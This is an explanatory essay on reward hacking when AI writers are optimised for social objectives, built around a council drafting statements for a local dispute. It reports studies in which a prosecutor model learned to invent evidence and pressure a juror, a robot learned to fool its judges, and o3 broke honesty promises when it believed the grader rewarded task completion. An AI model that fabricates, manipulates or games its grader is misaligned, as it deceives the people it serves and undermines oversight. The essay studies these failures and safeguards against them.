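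Dharna and colleagues think the labellers probably favoured wedding stories consistently. If so, the model produced what the labellers preferred. Christiano suggested instead that the reward model measured sentiment poorly and identified weddings as happy with more confidence than other happy events. In that case, labellers might have liked a story about a reunion just as much. A few hundred comparisons between weddings and other happy endings would probably have shown which explanation was right. But even labellers who love weddings were judging one story at a time, so their labels didn't record whether they would object to reading the same ending every day.

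Fresh labels can also fail as a test if the labellers misjudge what they see. In one of Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments, people watched a simulated robot through a single camera and judged whether it had grasped an object. The robot learned to hold its claw between the camera and the object, so it only seemed to be grasping the object. New judges watching through the same camera would have approved too. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth. Residents who label a draft without knowing whether its claims are true are in much the same position as those judges.

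### Rewarding a change of mind

The council might skip ratings and reward whatever changes people's views of the other camp. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) studied this type of reward in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, using records of 1,221 criminal trials held in London between 1674 and 1913. One language model, acting as prosecutor, had three turns to persuade another, acting as a juror, to convict. After each turn, the juror stated its probability of convicting. The prosecutor's reward was the total rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

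The rules let the prosecutor use only a fixed list of evidence for each case, so the researchers could identify anything it made up. They classified 11 of 42 persuasion strategies as misaligned, including giving false information, making threats and pressing the juror to change its belief.

After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the prosecutor was far more persuasive. Against a stubborn juror, who started at 10%, the smaller of the two main models increased its average rise from 49 to 86 percentage points, out of a possible 90. The number of different misaligned strategies per trial grew by more than 25%. Invented claims more than quadrupled, and with the stubborn juror they went from about one per trial to more than six. They also became more common when the models sold a house or gave nutrition advice, two settings they had not been trained in.

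Wei and colleagues examined 8,800 conversations to see which strategies were associated with a higher final probability, after controlling for the strength of each case and for differences between models and prompts. Misrepresentation, false information and pressure on the juror's beliefs were among the most successful, but logical argument also did well. The reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest strategies, so training could reinforce whichever were easiest for the model. Similarly, a writer that the council rewarded for changing parents' views of shopkeepers could report that the shopkeepers had offered to pay for a new crossing, whether or not they had.

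The prosecutor sometimes invented claims that it couldn't recognise as false, so it wasn't always lying. Its inventions became more blatant over training, but when the researchers asked the models whether their invented claims were true, versions from later in training accepted more of them than earlier versions did. They did worse still when asked in the middle of the argument.

The reward here was the juror's own stated belief, so there was no learned score that could have misjudged it. But the juror was a language model, which may have been a flawed stand-in for a person. Trained prosecutors wrote sentences such as "I urge you to update your belief", which directly target the number the juror is about to report. A human juror might find this odd, and the study doesn't show how much of the effect would carry over to people.

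### Engagement and slant in the news

Rewarding engagement can favour polarising content even when a system invents nothing. In *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rate how engaging and how polarising 13,508 New York Times articles were. They checked its ratings against human ratings of about 1,000 articles. The more engaging articles tended to be more polarising, even among articles on similar topics.

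When the researchers told GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the articles to be more engaging, the new versions were also more polarising on average, and the largest increases in engagement came with the largest increases in polarisation. Asking for less engaging versions had the opposite effect. They then trained an open model on comparisons that favoured the more engaging text, and it too wrote more polarising articles. In both cases, the slant was not requested but came with the wording, tone and choice of detail that make a text engaging.

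A second version of the model also learned from comparisons about polarisation. In ratings by two other language models and by people, it raised engagement without significantly raising polarisation. It did so mainly by changing features that matter a great deal for polarisation and less for engagement, such as provocative language and the balance of perspectives. This is encouraging for the council because it suggests that a statement can be engaging without being divisive. But placing more weight on low polarisation usually reduced engagement somewhat.

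In this study, "polarisation" means how far an article leans to the left or right, and "engagement" is a rating of the text. Cheng and colleagues therefore show what happens to articles, but a more slanted article may or may not make its readers colder towards the other side.

### Facebook's two attempts

Facebook came closer to a social objective, and its first attempt used a formula with no labels about relationships. In December 2017, after engagement fell, the company planned a new metric called "meaningful social interactions". According to CNN's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the metric gave points for things such as likes, comments and replies to event invitations, and took account of how the people involved knew each other. Facebook began ranking its news feed this way in early 2018. It wanted people to spend more time interacting with friends and family and less time passively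 reading professional content.

Internal documents obtained by The Wall Street Journal (2021) show that staff warned Facebook was becoming an angrier place. Company researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism, which drew the comments and reactions that the News Feed formula rewarded. A team of data scientists wrote of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'* adds that parties in the European Union, Taiwan and India told the company that the change to the formula had "forced them to skew negative".

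The formula gave points for quarrels in the comments just as it did for friendly conversations, so it would have been a poor measure even if writers had not responded to it, and their response made it worse. In the chatbot cases, training changed the system's own outputs, but here thousands of people outside the company did the optimising. Tests on posts written before 2018 could not have shown what these people would write afterwards.

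It is less certain how much harm the change did. Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* reports that Facebook defended the change as intended to improve people's experience by favouring posts that inspire interactions, particularly conversations. Outside researchers found a shift in favour of Republican groups from late 2018, but one of them said nobody could establish the cause without seeing the algorithm itself, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. The internal memos are good evidence of how publishers and parties responded, but weaker evidence of any effect on how users felt about each other.

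By 2020, Facebook had tried a much better label. It asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", according to a New York Times report quoted in *Roiled by election, Facebook struggles to balance civility and growth*. Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated "bad for the world". The company trained a model to predict these answers and moved posts down the feed if the model predicted a high chance of a "bad for the world" rating.

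In early tests, this reduced the visibility of objectionable content, but people also opened Facebook less often. An internal summary read, "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". Gizmodo reports that the company then adopted a milder version with less effect on usage. As far as these reports show, the predictor worked, but executives gave more weight to usage. A better label helps only if the organisation is willing to act on it even if another metric gets worse.

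### Do models learn to seek approval as such?

The behaviour described so far does not require a model to have any idea of a reward. A chatbot can pick up the habit of writing "bye" because training made the word more probable. A more worrying possibility is that a model learns to work out what its grader, the process that scores its outputs, rewards. If the grader began to reward blunt answers, a model with only a habit of flattery would keep flattering, but a model trying to score well would become blunt, and would look well behaved whenever it believed that the grader rewarded good behaviour.

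A reward-seeking model and one that follows its designers' intentions behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the designers want. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who value honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Neither set described how AI systems behave, so the models had no example to imitate.

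Giving the two parties opposite wishes is essential, because in early trials that described only one party's preference, models assumed the others shared it. A model that did what the grader liked might therefore have been trying to please its developers. The researchers also avoided simply stating the grader's wishes in the prompt, because capable models sometimes recognise this as a test and choose the answer they expect the evaluator to prefer.

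They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. In one coding exercise, the model could complete its task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Promise broken if the grader rewards completion | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
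| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

To compare such gaps fairly, Højmark and colleagues use log-odds, the logarithm of the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). The gap is 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. The belief that the grader rewarded completion therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and by 68 late.

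The low figure of 9% is as troubling as the high one. The late version usually kept its promise when it predicted that honesty would benefit it, so a developer who tested it only under those conditions would have found little wrong.

The researchers found a similar trend with trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, which makes it less likely that the result about promises came from some peculiarity of the documents. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models on average sided increasingly with the grader against users, company leaders and an invented European law as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some tasks than in others. The balance between two parties changed comparatively little when neither was the grader. When the researchers trained a model to please a particular party, the method correctly identified that party. In a separate open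 model, gpt-oss-120b, training to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it believes a grader wants, but it all comes from coding, where programs often do the grading and there are clear cues about what they check. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested, and note that a model might reason about graders when writing code but rely on rough habits for pleasing people in ordinary chat. A model trained on human ratings might never form a clear idea of the raters, because their tastes vary and they leave fewer clues than a test script.

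The same method could test this directly. One copy of a model would read documents in which raters reward agreement and developers want candour, and another would read documents in which the preferences are reversed. If the first copy then told a shopkeeper and a parent that each was right, and the second told both what they had overlooked, the model would be following the raters. When asked about sycophancy in the online discussion of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, one of the researchers said the technique should extend to it, but that the team had done little to explore such uses.

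## Safeguards and how well they work

Most safeguards against reward hacking protect the fourth assumption, that the score stays accurate under optimisation. Few of them help with the second, that the drafts residents prefer also improve relations between the camps. A safeguard can therefore work as intended and still leave the town with popular statements that don't improve those relations.

### Limits on optimisation

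The simplest safeguard is to optimise less. A developer can penalise divergence from the starting policy, choose from only a few drafts, or stop training early. These methods keep the system's outputs close to the kinds of draft that residents labelled, where the reward model is most reliable.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that, for best-of-n selection and some related methods, the average true reward changes direction at most once as n, the number of drafts, grows. If choosing from 16 drafts gives better results than choosing from 4, and choosing from 64 gives worse results than 16, there is no need to try more than 64. Their algorithm finds the peak, but it needs true-reward scores for a sample of outputs. In one experiment, a larger reward model provided these scores for 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts.

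The council can't score drafts by their true effect, but it could test whether choosing from more drafts changes the results. It could send four groups of residents statements chosen from 1, 4, 16 or 64 drafts, then survey each group. By the earlier estimate, detecting a two-point difference would take about 2,450 people per group, or 9,800 in total. That is too many for one town, but far fewer than the millions needed to build a reward model from surveys.

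Early stopping also needs a measure other than the reward. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a model to write counsellors' replies, using a reward model based on clinical psychologists' preferences. The reward kept rising, but the score on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end of training. Stopping at the peak would have kept the better model, but the peak could not be identified from the reward alone.

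Developers have the same problem when they choose how strongly to limit drift. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared a KL penalty with two alternatives, one of which periodically resets the penalty's reference point to the current policy. The KL penalty worked fairly well, and resetting the reference point sometimes worked better. But the researchers had to search for the best strength of each method, using another language model to judge the results.

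Staying close to the starting policy helps only if that policy is good. Language models are often sycophantic before any preference training, and a strict limit on divergence would preserve that sycophancy. Divergence also measures only how much the outputs change, not whether they improve.

One small study suggests that penalising a model early on for moving away from its starting point can increase reward hacking later. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a model with weak, medium and strong penalties of this kind, then optimised each against learned rewards. Versions with stronger penalties showed more reward hacking, but three versions would fall in this order by chance one time in six. The researchers attributed the result to strong penalties making a model's output less varied, yet variety was almost the same in all three.

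### Several reward models and cautious scores

Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust drafts they score differently. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last two are pessimistic, because disagreement lowers the combined score.

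Suppose three reward models give statement A scores of 8, 8 and 2, and all give statement B a 5. The variance of A's scores is 8.

| Rule | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 5 | A |
| Mean minus half the variance | 2 | 5 | B |
| Minimum | 2 | 5 | B |

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are limits or approximations of one formula, in which a number τ sets the degree of caution:

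cautious score = −τ × log(average of exp(−r/τ))

A very large τ gives the mean and a very small one gives the minimum. For these two statements, the choice switches from A to B when τ falls below about 4.3.

Caution helps if the third model was right to give A a 2. It may have learned from its data that A's wording offends people, which the other two models may have missed. In that case, taking the minimum score prevents a mistake. But if the third model is wrong, taking the minimum leaves the council with a worse statement.

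Neither rule helps if all three models make the same mistake. Suppose they learned from the same residents, who enjoy flattery, and statement C flatters both camps. Each model gives C a 7, although its real value for relations is 3. C then has the highest mean, the highest minimum and zero variance, so it wins under every rule in the table.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that an error shared by every model in an ensemble can't be detected from the models' scores alone. If three models each give an output a 7, it could deserve a 7, or it could deserve a 3 and every model overrates it by 4. Distinguishing these cases requires evidence from outside the ensemble.

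Shared errors also reduce the benefit of adding models. If J models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the variance of the error only as much as this number of independent models would:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

Afrin and Shihab found that panels of four real reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation between the models of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 1.8 independent ones.

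Early experiments on ensembles reached different conclusions, and shared errors probably explain much of the difference. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same labels with different random starting points. Pessimistic rules for combining the models' scores showed no overoptimisation in best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 answers. In reinforcement learning, preventing overoptimisation with these rules also required a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model, it required a weight of 0.2, which made the final policy noticeably worse.

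However, those labels came from a gold reward model, sometimes with random noise added. They therefore had no consistent bias, and the only remaining errors were ones that differ between models, which an ensemble can reduce.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences for two of their three tasks and found more reward hacking. Ensembles still beat single reward models, especially when their members were pretrained separately. For summaries of Reddit posts, the outputs chosen by a separately pretrained ensemble beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 85% for an average single model. But after reinforcement learning with an ensemble, summaries doubled in length, and about half of an assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. All the members scored these changes as improvements,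 so disagreement between their scores could not reveal the problem.

Using more varied models has not solved the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the judgements of four language models from different developers. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, ensembles of five models chose slightly better answers than single models, but no rule for combining their scores clearly beat a plain average. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so small differences between the rules would have been hard to see.

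Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, improved accuracy by lowering the scores of unusual answers. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal response to ordinary answers, and treated a large prediction error as a sign that an answer was unusual. When they chose from 512 answers to mathematics problems, accuracy was 81.1% with this penalty and 71.5% without it. On a harder reasoning test, accuracy was 11.0% with the penalty and 1.7% without it, but it was 22.1% when they ignored the reward model and chose the most typical answer.

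Typical answers to mathematics problems may well be right more often than unusual ones. But a language model's typical statement about a local dispute is probably polite and vague, and a draft that gives the shopkeepers' delivery times would be unusual. The same penalty on unusual outputs could therefore remove the most useful drafts.

The council should also distinguish disagreement among models from disagreement among people. If three models trained on the same labels disagree about a draft, they probably need more data. If one model was trained on shopkeepers' labels and two on parents' labels, a score of 2 from the first and 8 from each of the others could accurately describe a dispute between the groups, and more data wouldn't remove it. Using the lowest score would then be a decision about fairness, like choosing the welfare function for a consensus statement.

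### Several rewards, with weights or limits

A developer can also score each aim separately. Developers usually combine the scores in a weighted sum, which lets a large gain on one aim make up for a loss on another. Suppose draft D scores 9 for general approval and 2 for fairness to shopkeepers, while draft E scores 6 and 5. With weights of 0.7 for approval and 0.3 for fairness, D wins by 6.9 to 5.7.

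A constraint prevents this trade by setting a minimum. If fairness must be at least 4, only E qualifies. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a well-known version called Safe RLHF, which learns a reward r from labels of helpfulness and a cost c from labels of harm. Training then solves:

maximise average r − β × KL divergence, with average c at most τ

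Here τ is the highest acceptable average cost. Developers usually enforce the limit by giving the cost a weight that grows during training whenever the policy exceeds the limit. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that Moskovitz and colleagues used a similar method to reduce overoptimisation, setting a threshold for each reward in a mixture.

A limit on average fairness still allows some unfair statements. A policy that writes D a third of the time and E the rest has an average fairness of 4, so it meets the limit. Its average approval is 7, higher than if it always wrote E. Training could therefore produce a policy that treats shopkeepers unfairly at one meeting in three. To prevent this, the council would need a limit on every statement, or at least on how often a statement may fall below the minimum.

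*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that the method for enforcing the limit has guarantees that hold only for an average over policies, and that averaging a large model's parameters doesn't produce such a policy. The paper proposes a fixed penalty whenever the policy exceeds the limit.

Constraints work on the scores they control. In an experiment in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026), a policy chose between two answers to each prompt, aiming for safety while keeping a helpfulness score above a threshold. The starting policy missed the threshold by 0.24. The constrained policy met it on about 7,000 test examples, although the score was only a learned reward model's estimate of helpfulness.

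For the council, separate limits mainly protect the third assumption, because the parents' enthusiasm can no longer hide the shopkeepers' objections. The limits can't correct the model's errors in predicting shopkeepers' reactions. A system searching for approval will tend to find drafts that seem to meet the shopkeepers' minimum only because the model overrates those drafts.

### Fresh labels and new penalties

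When a system starts to write unfamiliar drafts, the council can ask residents to label them. In the earlier example, 2% of a language model's drafts mostly flattered their readers, but 28% of best-of-16 winners did. Residents who labelled a hundred pairs of winners would therefore see about 56 flattering drafts, compared with about 4 in a hundred pairs of ordinary drafts. New labels on the winners are much more likely to cover the drafts that the reward model gets wrong.

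Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of relabelling, using a gold reward model instead of people to label preferences on 1,000 prompts in each round. Overoptimisation decreased, mostly in the first three rounds, but some remained after the fourth. The best method trained the reward model on all the labels collected so far and restarted the policy from its original version each round. Policies that continued from an overoptimised version often failed to recover, so a council whose AI writer had become overoptimised would do better to restart from the original version.

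Relabelling works less well if residents like the bad drafts. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other in ways that preserve their shared blind spots.

Baldo and colleagues tried to find bad habits in a model's replies without asking people. Every five training steps, a large language model read 32 recent replies and their reward scores, looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour, and could add a rule against one. A smaller model then checked every reply and subtracted 0.5 from its reward for each rule it broke. The researchers also tried this on short stories.

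| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, about 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Retraining the reward model on the habits the researchers had discovered did not prevent further reward hacking, and writing new penalties during training still gave better results.

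This is one of the more promising methods for open-ended writing, although the benchmarks don't measure whether patients benefit. It also relies on a language model to identify bad habits. Repeated openings are easy to recognise as one, but the model might also penalise complaints about deliveries. In an earlier study, a language model turned "social harmony" into a rule against contentious corrections, so the council should read every penalty before it takes effect.

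### Help for raters and a human decision

Giving raters better information can bring their labels closer to what the designers want, which makes the second assumption more likely to hold. The depth cues in the robot-grasping experiment worked this way. For Community Notes, Li and colleagues suggest that one AI system could attack a note by checking its sources and looking for counter-evidence while another defended it, and the rater would judge between their arguments. Li and colleagues have not tested this, and they acknowledge that such assistants may make the same errors as the AI that wrote the note.

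Raters need help both with checking a draft's facts and with predicting its effects on people, but only the facts are easy to check. An AI critic could help residents notice that a draft leaves out the delivery problem, or that the shopkeepers never offered to pay for a crossing. It would be much harder to predict whether a frank paragraph about deliveries would calm the meeting or start a quarrel.

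Li and colleagues also want people to keep the final decision, so they propose that both AI systems and people write notes but only people rate them. They argue that public trust in Community Notes depends on who evaluates the notes, regardless of who writes them. To save raters' time, they suggest adapting approved notes to similar posts and letting people reject a poor match. The council should be wary of reusing statements like this, because wording that worked in one town may touch on an old grievance in another.

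Having people decide protects well against obvious failures, such as a writer that says goodbye in every message, but less well against statements that please them. They also choose only from the drafts they see, after a reward model may have removed hundreds of others. The council could give a panel from both camps three high-scoring drafts and two random ones, without saying which are which. If the panel often preferred the random drafts, selecting by score would be removing things that people value. The panel should also be free to reject all five.

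### Testing the outcome

A randomised trial of the outcome is the only safeguard that tests the second assumption directly. Some meetings would open with a statement from the new system and others with one from the old system or a person, and a survey would compare relations between the camps. The trial tests the whole process from labels to outcome, so it can detect a problem even if nobody knows which assumption failed. It still depends on the first assumption, because a harmful system can pass the trial if the survey is poor.

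Release should depend on a measure that played no part in training. In OpenAI's trial of its GPT-4o update, the measures were too similar to the training reward to give much warning. The measure should also cover harms that the objective leaves out. The megastudy's "exhausted majority" message would have passed a release rule based only on hostility, despite its effect on support for undemocratic practices.

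A measure can lose its value as a test even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a supplier tests 20 new versions that are no better than the old one. If the tests are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look significantly better. Releasing that version would amount to best-of-20 selection on survey noise. The supplier should limit the number of attempts and retest the winner on new people.

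Even if the council only wants to know that a new system does no harm, it still needs a large trial. If the two versions are equally good, showing that the new one is not two points worse takes about as many people as detecting a two-point improvement. The earlier estimate, with whole meetings as the unit, was about 170 meetings per version. A supplier that serves hundreds of towns could run a trial of that size, and could repeat it each year in case people's reactions change. A single council would have to rely on the supplier's results or pool its own with those of other towns.

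Trials also need someone with the authority to act on the results. When Facebook's "bad for the world" ranking reduced usage, the company weakened it. A release rule would have to specify in advance which result takes priority if relations improve and usage falls.

### Who chooses the objective

None of these safeguards determines what the system should aim for. The council wants a calm meeting, which suits whoever benefits if nothing changes. Shopkeepers who expect to lose their deliveries may prefer an angry meeting that the council can't ignore. Every weight, minimum and survey question in the system favours some view of what a good meeting is.

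Community Notes gives people only part of this choice. Volunteers rate whether each note is helpful, but the platform sets the formula and the threshold for display. In the town, residents from both camps should be able to see the objective and the survey questions before the council uses them, challenge individual statements, and ask for separate results for each camp. They should also be able to argue against using the system in this dispute at all. Someone other than the supplier would have to hear these objections, because the supplier will want to show that its product works.

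### Whether to optimise at all

The main argument for optimising a social objective is that a system without one isn't neutral, which is similar to Ovadya and Thorburn's case for measuring division. A chatbot that drafts the council's statement without a social objective will still follow habits from its training, perhaps including telling the clerk what the clerk wants to hear. If the objective is stated, residents can at least criticise it and researchers can test it.

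This is a strong argument for measuring social effects, but a weaker one for maximising a score that predicts them. The best field experiments found improvements of about two points on a 100-point scale, using fixed ranking rules that had not been heavily optimised against a learned cohesion score. A developer who optimises much harder would be relying on the reward model where the least evidence supports it, in the hope of a gain that would be hard to detect.

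The council could avoid some of this risk by using the score only for audits, for example to find past statements that one camp would probably have resented. The score wouldn't then need to stay accurate under optimisation, as long as nobody was rewarded for a good result. If the supplier's contract depended on the audit, the supplier would again have a reason to optimise for the score.

The council could also reject the lowest-scoring drafts and pick one of the rest at random. Rejecting the bottom quarter makes any remaining draft at most a third more likely to appear. The flattering draft that appeared 2% of the time would then appear 2.7% of the time, compared with 28% under best-of-16. But if quality follows a bell curve and the scores are perfect, this screening improves the average draft by only 0.42 standard deviations, compared with 1.77 for best-of-16.

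A third possibility is to offer several drafts. The council might show residents the draft that shopkeepers are predicted to like most, the one that parents are predicted to like most, and the one predicted to do best with whoever likes it least. Residents could then see what each compromise leaves out and suggest changes. This takes more of their time than reading a single finished statement, and they might still choose the vaguest draft. But an error in the score would affect which drafts they discuss, and they could correct it before the meeting.

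A council with a single dispute can more easily defend these weaker uses, because it can't run a trial large enough to show that stronger optimisation helps. A supplier that works with hundreds of towns has a better case for optimising more strongly, since it could do so in small steps and test each one. A social media platform could test even more easily, and its ranking already affects how millions of people see one another.
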